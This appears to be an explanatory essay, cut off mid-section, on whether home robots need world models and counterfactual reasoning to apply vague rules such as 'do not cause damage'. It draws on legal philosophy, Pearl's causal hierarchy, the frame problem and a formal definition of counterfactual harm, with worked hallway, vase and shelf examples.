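# Do robots need counterfactual reasoning and world models to follow ambiguous rules?

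## What does it mean for a robot to apply an ambiguous rule?

Robots that work in homes and on public roads have to follow rules that people wrote for other people. These rules use ordinary words without exact limits, such as "harm", "disturb" or "damage", and whether an action breaks them often depends on its effects. Legal philosophers have long argued over how far a rule's wording settles the cases it covers. Theorists of causation have worked out what it takes to predict an action's effects, and what more it takes to tell what difference the action made. A robot following a rule such as "do no harm" faces both problems, because it has to judge what counts as harm and whether its actions cause it.

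Suppose a home robot has to clear a hallway in the evening. Boxes stand along one wall, and a vase stands on a narrow, wobbly table. The study opens off the hallway, and someone is asleep behind the door at the far end. The household has given the robot three rules: "stay out of the study", "do not disturb anyone" and "do not cause damage". The robot can carry the boxes or drag them, and it can start now or wait until morning. For each option, it has to decide whether it would break any of the three rules.

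### Ambiguity, vagueness and open texture

Words can be unclear in several ways, and the remedies differ. Strictly, a word is ambiguous if it has more than one meaning. The encyclopedia entry *Ambiguity* gives "bat" as an example. "Study" is another, since "stay out of the study" could mean not to enter a room or not to take part in a research project. A listener who knows the setting picks the right meaning.

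According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, a term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases. "Disturb" has many, because sounds of every loudness lie between the hum of a motor in the hallway, which disturbs nobody, and the crash of a dropped box, which disturbs the whole house. The household could settle these cases by setting a limit, say 40 decibels at the bedroom door. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, illustrate the same remedy with "tall", which speakers can agree to use for any man of at least 1.835 metres.

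A fixed number does not help with open texture, which the philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced in 1945. Shapiro and Roberts say a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the facts about the object settle whether the word applies. Waismann imagined an animal next door that looks and purrs like a cat but later grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying, and a metal that passes every chemical test for gold but gives off a new kind of radiation. Speakers could amend their definitions after either discovery, but they could not have covered every such case in advance. Shapiro and Roberts trace many of these cases to an assumption that fails. "Mother" caused no trouble while people could presume that the woman who produced the egg also carried the child. Reproductive technology separated the two roles, and speakers had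 to extend the word, split it or coin new ones.

Philosophers disagree about how far the phenomenon reaches. Many hold that words for natural kinds, such as "gold", escape it because science will discover their boundaries. But house rules mostly use words for things people make, whose boundaries science can't discover. Suppose the family knocks down the wall between the study and the hallway and leaves the desk where it was. Their earlier use of "study" assumed a wall and a door, so the robot can't work out from it where the study now begins.

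In everyday speech people call all of this ambiguity, as the entry *Ambiguity* observes, and in that broad sense a rule is ambiguous whenever its words leave it unclear whether some cases fall under it. Few practical rules avoid this. *How Should AI Interpret Rules?* (2021) argues that because open-textured terms are common throughout real rules, a system that cannot reason about them cannot follow laws, keep written agreements or obey any but trivial commands. Even a rule about a place needs interpreting. In *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot arm push a cube across a grid with one forbidden cell. They point out that the ban may apply to the centre of the cube or to its whole footprint, and that a planner may check it at intervals or continuously along the path. The home robot faces the same choice if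 its elbow swings through the study doorway while its wheels stay in the hall.

### Vehicles in the park

The most famous example of an unclear rule comes from the legal philosopher Hart (1958), who imagined a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes is open to argument. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, thinks Hart took the aeroplane example from *McBoyle v. United States*, a Supreme Court case about whether an aeroplane was a vehicle under a federal statute on stolen vehicles.

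Hart held that general words must have standard instances, because people could not otherwise communicate rules. Every such word therefore has a core of settled meaning and a surrounding "penumbra" of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard instance and lack others. Deduction cannot settle these cases. If a rule bans vehicles from a park, deducing that it bans roller skates requires the premise that roller skates are vehicles, and that premise is in doubt. Somebody has to decide, and on Hart's account a sound decision draws on some idea of what the law ought to be.

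On this picture, a robot's designers could train a classifier on standard instances, let the robot apply the rule unaided in the core, and have it ask a person about everything else. But Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, argued that even judges cannot apply a rule in its core without considering its purpose. He imagined local patriots who want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Fuller thought that nobody could say whether the rule excludes the truck without asking what the rule was for. He explained easy cases by purpose too. People exclude a noisy car without a second thought because they can see that it would defeat any likely purpose of the rule, whether quiet or the safety of people walking there.

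Fuller's other example is a law against sleeping in railway stations. Police arrest a passenger who was waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning, sitting upright and gently snoring. They also arrest a man who had settled down with a blanket and pillow but had not yet fallen asleep. By the plain meaning of "sleep", only the passenger broke the law, yet Fuller asked whether a judge who fined only the man with the blanket would be unfaithful to the law.

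Schauer thinks the station is the better example, because the snoring passenger is clearly asleep, whereas a truck fixed to a pedestal has arguably stopped being a vehicle, so the rule's words and purpose no longer conflict. He also uses the truck to argue against Fuller's theory of language. The case is troubling only because a truck is a vehicle. If the patriots had wanted to plant a memorial bed of poppies, nobody would have thought to cite the rule. Words therefore carry some meaning before anyone asks about purpose. The remaining dispute is whether an official may depart from that meaning when it leads to a poor result.

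Because quiet and safety depend on what happens after something enters the park, a robot that applied the park rule in Fuller's way would have to predict whether the thing at the gate will make noise or run somebody over. Classifying it as a truck would not be enough. The robot would also need to find out which purpose the rule-makers had in mind, which it could not learn by predicting noise or injury.

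### Recognition, prediction and comparison

Applying an ambiguous rule involves three operations. Recognition means identifying that a case falls under a word, such as that a room is "the study" or a person is "asleep". Prediction means estimating what will happen if the robot takes a given action. Comparison means comparing that outcome with what would have happened in the same situation if the robot had acted differently. The alternative used for comparison, such as doing nothing, is called the baseline.

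Prediction and comparison correspond to two levels in computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) match the hierarchy's levels to seeing, doing and imagining.

| Level | Activity | Medical example | In the hallway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Seeing | What does a symptom tell us about a disease? | Does a closed bedroom door suggest that someone is asleep? |
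| Intervention | Doing | If I take aspirin, will my headache go? | If the robot drags the box, will the sleeper wake? |
| Counterfactual | Imagining | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? | She woke up. Would she have slept on had the robot waited? |

The perceptual part of recognition belongs on the lowest level of the hierarchy, where Bareinboim and colleagues also put telling from pixels whether a picture contains a dog or a cat. Whether "study" still covers a room without a wall is not a causal question, so it has no place in the hierarchy.

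Prediction and comparison are easy to confuse because both begin with "what if". *Causality in the human niche* (2025) separates them by their wording. A question about an intervention asks what would happen if someone did something, and the answer often holds for a whole population. A counterfactual question asks what would have happened, all else being equal, and can concern a single event. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* points out that a model able to answer counterfactual questions can also answer questions about interventions, but not the reverse, since even a controlled experiment leaves counterfactuals about individuals open. Researchers cannot go back and withhold a drug from patients who have already taken it. Courts still routinely ask counterfactual questions. In a civil case, the defendant caused the injury if it probably would not have occurred without the defendant's action.

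### World models and structural causal models

A robot can get its predictions from a world model. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the term back to 1943 and defines a world model as a model that takes the current state and an action as input and predicts the next state or a series of later states. The state may consist of camera images, a compressed numerical code or symbolic facts such as "the vase is on the table". A world model has to capture how the future changes with the robot's own actions, so generating convincing video is not enough to make a program a world model.

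Many current robots run instead on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction directly into movements. It outputs a sequence of actions without describing what will follow from them. However, Hou and colleagues note that some researchers use "world model" for predictive structure hidden inside such networks, so a robot without a separate world model may still make predictions.

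The usual tool for comparison is a structural causal model. It contains background variables, which represent chance and everything the model does not explain, and a probability distribution over their values. It also contains the variables of interest, each with an equation that computes its value from its direct causes and the background variables.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a table leg is loose and, independently, a 20% chance that a draught will blow over the vase in the hallway. The vase breaks if the robot drags a box past while the leg is loose, or if the draught comes. The predicted probability of breakage is then 1 − (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.6 if the robot drags the box past, and 0.2 if it waits.

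Suppose the robot has dragged the box and the vase has broken. The standard method for working out whether it would have broken anyway has three steps. In the first, abduction, the robot works out which background conditions fit what happened: a loose leg without a draught (probability 0.4), a loose leg with a draught (0.1), or a firm leg with a draught (0.1). In the second, intervention, it changes the action in the model from dragging to waiting. In the third, prediction, it computes the outcome under those same conditions. The vase still breaks in the cases with a draught, which make up 0.2 of the total 0.6, so the chance that it would have broken anyway is one in three.

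A comparison between two actions has to keep the background the same. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) calls this the same-world constraint, and warns that a model can produce plausible futures for both actions and still fail as a counterfactual model because hidden circumstances differ between them. For example, if the simulated evening of dragging has a draught and the simulated evening of waiting doesn't, the robot will appear to have caused damage that the draught did.

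A world model can predict the effects of each action well without determining what would have happened if the robot had acted differently. For example, the sleeper in each of two households might wake on half of all nights, whether the robot carries the boxes or drags them. In the first household, she sleeps lightly on half the nights, and any work wakes her on those nights. In the second, dragging wakes her on half the nights and carrying wakes her on the other half, depending on which sounds reach her room. A world model that fits one household fits the other equally well. Yet after a night on which dragging woke her, carrying the boxes would also have woken her in the first household, but she would have slept on in the second. *WhatIf* (2026), a paper on robots that handle objects, states more generally that two structural models can give the same predictions for every action taken one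 at a time, but different answers about the difference an action makes in an individual case. Bareinboim and colleagues prove a broader theorem that data from one level of the hierarchy almost never settle questions on the levels above.

*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025), a study of causal reasoning in language models, notes that a counterfactual question reduces to an ordinary prediction when there are no unobserved factors, because the abduction step then has nothing to infer. If the robot could see the loose leg and feel the draught, it could run its world model once for dragging and once for waiting, and compare the results.

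### What the house rules seem to require

"Stay out of the study" looks like a rule that a robot can follow by recognition. The robot needs to know which space counts as the study and where its own body is. If it checks a movement before making it, it also needs a simple prediction of where its arm will end up. It doesn't need to consider how its presence in the study would affect anyone.

To follow the rule "do not disturb anyone", a robot has to do more than recognize that a person is asleep behind a door. Whether dragging the boxes breaks the rule depends on whether the noise will wake her, so the robot has to predict that. It may also have to compare the result with what would happen if it left the boxes alone. If her alarm clock was about to ring anyway, some people would say the robot didn't disturb her and others would say it did, because it woke her a minute early, and the word "disturb"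 allows both readings.

"Do not cause damage" seems to explicitly require a comparison, because of the verb "cause". A designer might try to avoid the comparison by limiting predicted damage, for example by forbidding any option with more than a one-in-ten chance of breaking something. In the hallway, that limit rules out both dragging the box, at 0.6, and waiting, at 0.2. If those are the only options, the robot has no permitted option, even though it would not be causing the draught. Subtracting the risk of waiting from the risk of each option solves this problem, because dragging adds 0.4 and waiting adds nothing. But both predictions are averages, so the subtraction does not show whether dragging would make the difference on this particular evening, with this table and this draught.

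It is an open question whether a robot needs a world model or counterfactual reasoning to follow such rules. It might do well enough by recognising the kinds of situation that people call disturbing or damaging. It might instead need a world model to predict the effects of each action, and it might also need to compare those effects with what would otherwise have happened under the same hidden conditions. The answer may differ between rules.

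## Which rules can a robot apply without predicting consequences?

A robot can break a rule by what it does, by where it is or by what happens afterwards. A rule depends on what happens afterwards if the robot could break it on one evening and keep it on another, even though the two evenings are identical until the robot has finished moving or speaking. "Do not cause damage" is such a rule, because a vase that the robot has knocked may settle on one evening and fall on the other. A robot that asserts something it believes to be false, by contrast, has broken "do not lie" whatever happens later.

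| Rule | What breaks it | What the robot must know before acting |
|---|---|---|
| Do not lie | A kind of act | What it believes and what its sentence means |
| Stay out of the study | A state | Where the study begins and where the next movement will take its body |
| Do not cause damage | A result | What will break if it acts, and perhaps what would break anyway |
| Do not endanger anyone | A risk | How likely an injury is, how bad it would be, and how much risk counts as danger |
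| Do not disturb anyone | Another person's reaction | What the person will notice and whether she will mind |

The rule "Do not wake the baby" is worded as a ban on an act but concerns a result, because no movement counts as waking the baby until the baby wakes. A robot can apply a rule against lying without predicting whether anyone will be deceived, because a lie doesn't have to fool anyone. Many definitions of lying include an intention to deceive, but the robot can look for that intention in its own plan.

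Judging whether a robot has endangered someone requires estimating what could have happened, even though the actual outcome doesn't matter. A robot that swings a knife through a crowded kitchen has endangered the cooks even if it touches none of them. For "do not disturb anyone", predicting the noise alone is not enough. The same noise may wake one person but not another, and someone who asked for a wake-up call at six will not object to one.

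A similar division appears in robot software. *Think and Do the Right Thing*, by Scheutz and Malle, describes two extensions to the program that carries out their robot's action scripts. The first compares each step with a list of forbidden actions and looks for a permitted alternative if it finds a match. The second adds a list of forbidden states, such as a patient becoming dehydrated. Such a state is often easier to specify than all the actions that could lead to it, but checking for it is much harder because the program must work out whether a planned state implies a forbidden one. If the planned state does not imply one, the reasoning may never end, and Scheutz and Malle say it is unclear how best to limit it.

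### Stopping at the study door

A person can check afterwards whether the robot stayed out of the study just by comparing its recorded positions with a floor plan. While it is moving, the robot must also account for its stopping distance. Suppose it rolls towards the doorway at 1 metre per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react and slows by 2 metres per second every second. It travels 0.2 metres before it starts to brake and 1² / (2 × 2) = 0.25 metres while braking. If it reacts only when it reaches the threshold, it stops 0.45 metres inside the study.

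A designer could do this calculation once and program the robot to brake whenever the doorway is 45 centimetres away. The robot would then need to know only its current distance from the door, because the designer has already made the prediction for one speed and one kind of floor. On a waxed floor that halves the braking force, the robot needs 70 centimetres to stop and ends up 25 centimetres inside. The same instruction would also stop a robot that was only passing the study door, 30 centimetres away, on its way along the hallway. The designer can fix both faults by making the braking distance depend on speed, direction and floor, but the robot is then forecasting where it will be over the next second.

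### Refusing an instruction

The roboticist Matthias Scheutz argued for much longer forecasts in an article for The Conversation. He was concerned about instructions that sound harmless but that a robot should refuse. A car might be told to back up while a dog sleeps behind it, or a kitchen robot might be told to lift a knife and walk forward while a chef stands in front of it. A ball thrown out of a window may land in the yard, or in the street and make a driver swerve. Since the instruction is the same either way, Scheutz concluded that robots must reason explicitly through an action's consequences and compare them with moral and social principles.

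The examples do not all support this equally well. A car with a rear sensor could protect the dog by following the rule "Do not reverse while anything is behind the car." The ball example is harder because the throw's safety depends on where the ball will go and what lies beyond the window. Scheutz adds a child who pretends to play catch and then ducks, so that the ball flies through the open window behind. To foresee this, the robot would have to predict the child's behaviour as well as the ball's path.

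*Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) describes a working robot that makes such refusals. It accepts an instruction only if it knows how to do the task, is physically able to do it, can do it now, has a role that obliges it to obey this person, and would violate no norm by obeying. One norm permits the robot to refuse anything that could harm someone, including itself.

In the demonstration, a person told a small humanoid robot standing near the edge of a surface to walk forward. The robot had no belief about danger, so it adopted the goal. Its walking routine then switched on the sonar, detected no support ahead and stopped. The robot explained this to the person. When the person repeated the order, the robot already believed there was no support ahead, so it refused because walking was unsafe. After the person promised to catch it, the robot walked forward.

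The robot applied a rule that Briggs and Scheutz had written by hand, without simulating a fall. Under this rule, moving one metre forward may harm the robot if there is no support ahead and no exception applies. The robot only had to detect that support was missing and look up the harm attached to that fact. The rule doesn't include where the person is standing, so it treats a promise from someone within reach the same as one from someone across the room. A robot that simulated the fall could tell the two apart if its model included the person's arms.

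Other refusals have little to do with consequences. *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues) gives the example of a contractor who asks a robot for one more plank, and the robot tears a board off the neighbour's fence. To avoid this, the robot needed to know whose fence it was, and predicting that the board would come loose would not have helped. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot taxi whose passenger demands a U-turn on an empty street. The taxi refuses because the turn is illegal, whether or not anyone is watching. The paper contrasts this with a robot guide dog that is told to go at a green light while a driver is running the red. The dog's refusal does depend on predicting where the car is about to be.

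Slavkovik and colleagues also point out that questioning every command would make a robot inefficient. The simplest remedy is a fixed set of commands to refuse, but they consider this not very robust. Alternatively, the robot could check feasibility, safety, norms and efficiency in turn, but only when something about the request raises a concern. It would still have to recognize that a command is worth checking before it predicts anything.

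### Why a rule-maker might not want a forecast

There is also a case for keeping the robot from thinking about consequences. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, describes a rule as an "entrenched" generalisation, meaning one that people follow even where it serves its purpose badly. A minimum driving age of sixteen is meant to ensure that drivers are responsible, but it excludes some fifteen-year-olds who would drive responsibly and allows some thirty-year-olds who don't. An official who treats the age limit as a rule turns away even the responsible fifteen-year-olds, while one who makes exceptions for them is using it as a rule of thumb.

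Following a rule in this way can cause harm. Scheutz and Malle imagine a care robot that is not allowed to give medicine without a supervisor's permission. The patient is in severe pain, the connection to the supervisor is down, and the robot knows that the painkiller is harmless. If the robot obeys the rule, the patient suffers needlessly.

Schauer accepts that rules produce some bad results, but replies that people who are free to depart from them produce bad results too, because they misjudge cases. The choice therefore depends on which errors do more harm. Suppose the rule is "never drag boxes after ten at night", and on 30 evenings out of 100 dragging would wake nobody. If waiting until morning causes one unit of inconvenience, the rule causes 30 units unnecessarily. A robot that decides by forecast avoids those delays, but on 5 other evenings it wrongly predicts that dragging will wake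 nobody. If waking someone causes 10 units of inconvenience, these mistakes cause 50, and the household is better off with the rule. If a better world model cuts the mistakes to 2, they cause only 20, and forecasting is better. This argument for simple rules therefore weakens as robots get better at prediction.

Schauer's other argument, which does not depend on accuracy, is that rules divide power between those who make them and those who apply them. The US Constitution sets the minimum age for senators at thirty, and Congress may not raise it to thirty-five by ordinary legislation, even if thirty-five would serve the rule's purpose better. Likewise, a family may want to decide for itself when the robot can move boxes at night, however good its forecasts become.

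Both arguments are mainly about weighing outcomes rather than predicting them. A robot under the rule "do not cause damage" should not consider whether a clear hallway is worth a broken vase, since the household has already decided that, but it still has to predict whether the vase will break. Entrenching a rule removes the need for prediction only if the rule's terms refer to something the robot can observe before it acts, such as the time of night.

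Schauer also doesn't think that rules must be absolute. He suggests that rules in American law have presumptive force, meaning that officials follow them unless they have a very strong reason not to. He tentatively proposes that a "peek", a quick check for obvious reasons, is enough, in response to the objection that officials can't tell whether such a reason exists without examining everything the rule was supposed to let them ignore. For a robot, that could mean obeying the ten o'clock rule by default while watching for a few alarming signs, such as smoke or a call for help.

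Lawyers draw a related distinction between rules and standards. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule in this narrower sense, while "drive safely" is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes them by when their content is settled. Legislators settle a rule's content before people act, whereas a court settles much of a standard's content afterwards. Rules usually cost more to write, and standards cost more to interpret each time someone applies them. People are also more likely to follow a rule when they can cheaply work out what it means for them. A manufacturer that sells the same robot to thousands of homes can spread the cost of writing a precise rule over all of them.

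But a rule whose content is fixed in advance can still require prediction. The limit of 40 decibels at the bedroom door is a rule in Kaplow's sense, and a robot must predict its own noise to stay within it. It does not have to make the harder prediction of whether the sleeper will wake. Designers can simplify other predictions in the same way, by replacing a remote result with an earlier sign of it. *When Robots Say No* (2025), which tests how robots refuse unsafe commands, includes a scenario in which a supervisor asks a robot to carry a crate loaded beyond the robot's rated capacity. Engineers have already worked out how much the robot can safely lift, so it can compare the crate's weight with that limit without simulating the drop.

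People often favour rules over standards because they expect standards to leave too much to the judgment of whoever applies them. That worry may matter less for machines. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) tested the language model GPT on a legal problem previously given to judges, and GPT followed the law every time under both a rule and a standard. Judges followed it somewhat more often under the rule, though the difference was not statistically significant. The result suggests that a language model can apply a standard consistently to known facts. It is not evidence that a robot can predict the facts, because a court deals with events that have already happened.

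### The frame problem

An old objection to robots that reason about consequences is that they would never finish reasoning. *Cognitive Wheels*, by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, illustrates this with a story about three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 knew that the bomb was also on the wagon, but had not worked out that pulling the wagon out would bring the bomb along.

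Its designers build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. R1D1 proves that removing the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes while it is proving that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels. The third robot, R2D1, can mark implications as relevant or irrelevant. It is still outside the room when the bomb goes off, adding thousands of irrelevant implications to a list of things to ignore.

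Dennett argues that better knowledge would not have saved R1D1. Even if the robot knew the exact probability of every effect of pulling the wagon, including a 0.997 chance that the bomb would stay on board, it would still have to find that fact among all the others in time. It needs a way to ignore most of what it knows without examining it first.

The name "frame problem" originally referred to a narrower problem. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes noticed in 1969 that a logical description of an action's effects does not specify what the action leaves unchanged. From "painting a thing changes its colour" and "moving a thing changes its position", a program cannot conclude that a box painted blue and then moved is still blue. Somebody has to add that moving does not affect colour. Almost every pair of an action and a property needs such a statement, so 20 actions and 500 properties require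 nearly 10,000. Logicians have since found ways to state once that things stay the same unless there is evidence of a change, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes this technical problem as more or less solved.

Philosophers still dispute the wider question of how a robot could determine what is relevant. Many programs update only the facts that an action directly concerns. When a robot with such a program takes a cup from a cupboard, it records the cup's new position but may miss that a spoon inside the cup has moved too. Defenders of such shortcuts reply that people also overlook things. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that designers cannot use human fallibility to decide which facts a program may ignore.

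A robot that simulates only a short time ahead avoids part of this problem. In a physics simulation, the bomb moves with the wagon it rests on, and nobody has to prove that the walls keep their colour. Suppose the home robot simulates five seconds of dragging a box, then checks the position of its body, the state of each breakable object and the noise at the bedroom door. It will not stall like R2D1, because it doesn't list things to ignore. It can still repeat R1's mistake. If the box has caught a laptop cable that is missing from the model, the robot will pull the laptop off the desk without foreseeing it. Fodor's objection applies here, since nothing in the simulation guarantees that the designer included the right objects or chose the right checks.

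Giving up prediction would not remove the difficulty. Dennett describes systems that rely on stored scripts for typical situations as an attempt to solve the frame problem in advance. They do well while the world matches the scripts, but when it doesn't, they behave like insects trapped in a fixed routine, and a designer has to patch them. A robot that recognises "disturbing" situations from a ready-made list has the same limitation, because someone had to decide which features to include. Some roboticists, following Rodney Brooks, avoid the logical version of the frame problem by building robots that act without detailed internal descriptions, but the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought Brooks's early robots sidestepped the problem instead of solving it.

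### Endless effects and undecidable questions

Even a robot that always picked out the relevant effects would face too many to follow. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, argue that a full moral judgment of an action would have to cover all its consequences, which no agent can do. In one of their examples, a runaway trolley is heading safely for an empty track, and a villain stands ready to switch it towards some workers. An onlooker can stop her only by shooting her, but doesn't know that she is changing her mind. In another version, she pulls the lever, but rust has jammed it. In both versions, the shot injures her without saving anyone, and a human onlooker would do no better than a robot.

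These cases limit what anyone can reasonably demand of a rule-follower, but short forecasts are still useful. The roboticist Alan Winfield had his robots predict ten seconds ahead. In the hallway, that would be long enough to foresee a vase falling, but not someone tripping at three in the morning over a box the robot had left there. The household can cover that case with a rule about a state, "leave nothing on the floor of the hallway", which the robot can check when it finishes work. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) similarly rules out perfect moral machines, because so many of the necessary calculations are intractable, and recommends aiming for the best that limited resources allow.

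Englert and colleagues also give a proof that seems more damaging. An engineer whom the guards suspect of sabotage delivers software for a railway switch and its complete source code. A robot must release her if the software is sound, and detain her if any input would make the software send a train towards the workers. The code determines the right choice, but no program can find it in every case.

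The proof starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop when run on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this for all programs and inputs. If one could, a programmer could use it to build a second program that takes any program as input, checks whether that program would stop when run on its own code, loops forever if it would, and stops otherwise. Run on its own code, this second program would stop if and only if it did not stop, which is a contradiction.

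For any program B with a fixed input, Englert and colleagues then describe control software that, on receiving a message of n characters, runs B for n steps. If B stops within those steps, the software throws the switch towards the workers. Otherwise it does nothing. Every run of this software is short and certain to end. But a message that triggers the switch exists if and only if B eventually stops, so a robot that could always tell whether such software was safe could also solve the halting problem.

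The difficulty comes from the infinite number of possible messages. A robot with a limited horizon only has to determine whether the software will throw the switch in the next ten seconds, given the message it has just received. The robot can do this by running a copy of the software, if its computer is fast enough. It can even check every message up to a fixed length, though this soon becomes impractical as the length grows, because there are already about 2.2 trillion strings of at most 40 binary digits. Englert and colleagues acknowledge that their result concerns the worst case, and that the undecidable cases might be rare and artificial.

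Englert and colleagues' robot is in an unusual position because it has no safe default. If it cannot decide, it either detains an innocent engineer or lets a saboteur go. A prohibition such as "do not endanger anyone" is easier to apply, since the robot may refuse any action that has not been shown to be safe. It will then turn down some harmless requests, and if its standard of proof is too strict, it will do hardly anything. Englert and colleagues recommend moving the burden of proof to the manufacturer, who would have to supply a computer-checkable proof that the software meets its specification. A program can always finish checking a proof it is given, even where no program could be sure of finding one.

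## When does judging harm take a counterfactual as well as a prediction?

Even a robot that refuses any action it cannot show to be safe has to know what counts as harm. Suppose a loose shelf has an even chance of falling tonight if nobody touches it. The robot tries to steady it, and the shelf falls anyway. If the household's rule was "do not cause damage", it matters whether the robot made the shelf fall or only failed to stop it from falling.

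On the counterfactual comparative account, the usual philosophical account of harm, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it, and benefits her if she would have been worse off without it. The robot therefore harmed the household only if the shelf would otherwise have stayed up. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) turned this account into a formula in *Counterfactual harm* and used it to argue that machines trained only on outcomes cannot reliably avoid causing harm.

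### Putting a number on harm

The formula needs a structural causal model of the situation, a utility function that scores each outcome for the person affected, and a default action to compare with. The right default varies. When judging a drug, it may be no treatment, and when judging a negligent doctor, it may be the treatment that the guidelines require.

Once the robot has taken an action a and seen an outcome y, it can use abduction, intervention and prediction, as for the broken vase, to work out which outcome y* the default action would have produced under the same hidden conditions. If y* would have been better, the harm is the difference in utility. If not, the harm is zero. When several values of y* are possible, the robot weights each by its probability:

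harm(a, y) = Σ P(y* | a, y) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y))

Benefit is the same sum with the subtraction reversed. Before acting, the robot does not know the outcome y, so it calculates the action's expected harm by averaging the harm over the outcomes the action might have.

Richens and colleagues show in Theorem 1 of the paper that an action's expected utility, minus that of the default, equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. This holds because, under any given conditions, the difference between the two outcomes is either a gain or a loss and is counted once. A machine that maximises expected utility therefore gives harm no more weight than benefit, and will accept ten more units of harm for ten more units of benefit. Richens and colleagues correct this by subtracting λ times the harm from the utility, where λ is the "harm aversion". With λ = 1, the machine needs two extra units of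 benefit to accept each extra unit of harm.

Harm aversion differs from ordinary caution about risk. In one of the paper's examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100 on average, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it and return her $80, or make a trade that adds $10 to whatever she earns. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, whatever the size of the penalty. It either rescales the investment or cancels it, because the penalty covers the market's swings as well as the assistant's own effects. The trade does no harm, because it cannot leave Alice worse off than she would have been without it. A harm-averse assistant therefore chooses it, provided that λ, the weight on harm, is about 12 or more. Below that, the assistant multiplies her investment by 20.

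### Two treatments and two ways to steady a shelf

Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive. They say doctors nevertheless favour treatment 1, because nobody who dies after it would have lived without it.

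Their causal model has three independent hidden traits. Half of patients are robust enough to recover untreated, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% have a fatal allergy to treatment 2. Treatment 1 fails only patients who are resistant and not robust. They would have died untreated, so its expected harm is 0. Treatment 2 kills everyone with the allergy, including robust patients, who would have recovered untreated. Patients who are both robust and allergic make up 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 of all patients, so its expected harm is 0.1.

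The same arithmetic applies to the shelf. If the robot leaves it alone, which is the default, it stays up half the time. The robot could push in a wedge, which grips 60% of the time and otherwise drops out, leaving the shelf as it was. It could also replace the old bracket with a new one, which holds 80% of the time. In the other 20%, the plaster crumbles and the shelf falls, however sound the old bracket was. If the plaster's condition is independent of the old bracket's, 100 such shelves turn out as follows.

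| What happens to the shelf | Wedge | New bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Stays up, and would have stayed up anyway | 50 | 40 |
| Stays up, but would have fallen (benefit) | 30 | 40 |
| Falls, and would have fallen anyway | 20 | 10 |
| Falls, but would have stayed up (harm) | 0 | 10 |

With either method, 80 shelves stay up. New brackets save ten more shelves than wedges do, but they also bring down ten that would have stayed up without them. Benefit minus harm is therefore 30 for both methods, as Theorem 1 requires. A robot told only to keep shelves up has no reason to prefer wedges, but the rule "do not cause damage" gives it one. The table also helps assign blame after an accident. If a shelf falls from a new bracket, there is an even chance that the robot is to blame, because 10 of the 20 shelves that fall would have stayed up without the new bracket.

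### What the outcome rates leave open

A robot could learn the 50% and the 80% from records of a few hundred shelves, but not the 0.1, because nobody can observe the same shelf on the same evening both with and without a new bracket. Out of 100 shelves, 50 would stay up if left alone and 20 would fall with a new bracket, but the robot can't tell from the records how many of those 20 are among the 50. It might be none, if the plaster crumbles only where the old bracket was already pulling out, or all 20, if the robot cracks the plaster only when it has to wrench out a firm bracket. Expected harm could therefore be anything from 0 to 0.2, and to narrow that range the robot has to know why new brackets fail.

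Wedges have the same success rate, so the records allow the same range for them. Their expected harm is 0 only because of how they work. A wedge that drops out leaves the shelf as it was.

The range can be narrower than this. Let p be the chance that an object survives if the robot leaves it alone, and q the chance that it survives if the robot acts. Expected harm is at least p − q, or zero if that is negative, and at most the smaller of p and 1 − q. The range's width is the smallest of p, 1 − p, q and 1 − q.

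If a vase on a solid table is certain to stand until morning unless the robot knocks it, then p = 1 and the limits coincide. The expected harm is the predicted chance of breaking the vase, and the robot needs no further counterfactual reasoning. Many objects in a quiet house are almost as certain to stay intact if the robot leaves them alone. With p = 0.99 and q = 0.8, expected harm lies between 0.19 and 0.20, which is precise enough for most purposes.

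Partial knowledge of the mechanism can also be enough. The vase on the wobbly table broke 60% of the time with dragging and 20% with waiting. From those rates alone, the expected harm of dragging could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. But dragging a box cannot protect a vase from a draught, so whenever the vase breaks with waiting, it would also have broken with dragging. The expected harm is therefore exactly 0.4, the difference between the two rates. The shelf is a harder case because it might have fallen anyway, and a new bracket can either save it or bring it down.

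### Why retraining does not help

Theorems 3 and 4 in *Counterfactual harm* address whether a designer could do without a causal model by training the robot on a better score. They apply to what Richens and colleagues call factual objectives, which are scores that depend only on what the robot did, the circumstances it observed and what happened. The average score of each action can therefore be calculated from records of outcomes. The usual rewards in machine learning, including those based on human feedback, are factual objectives.

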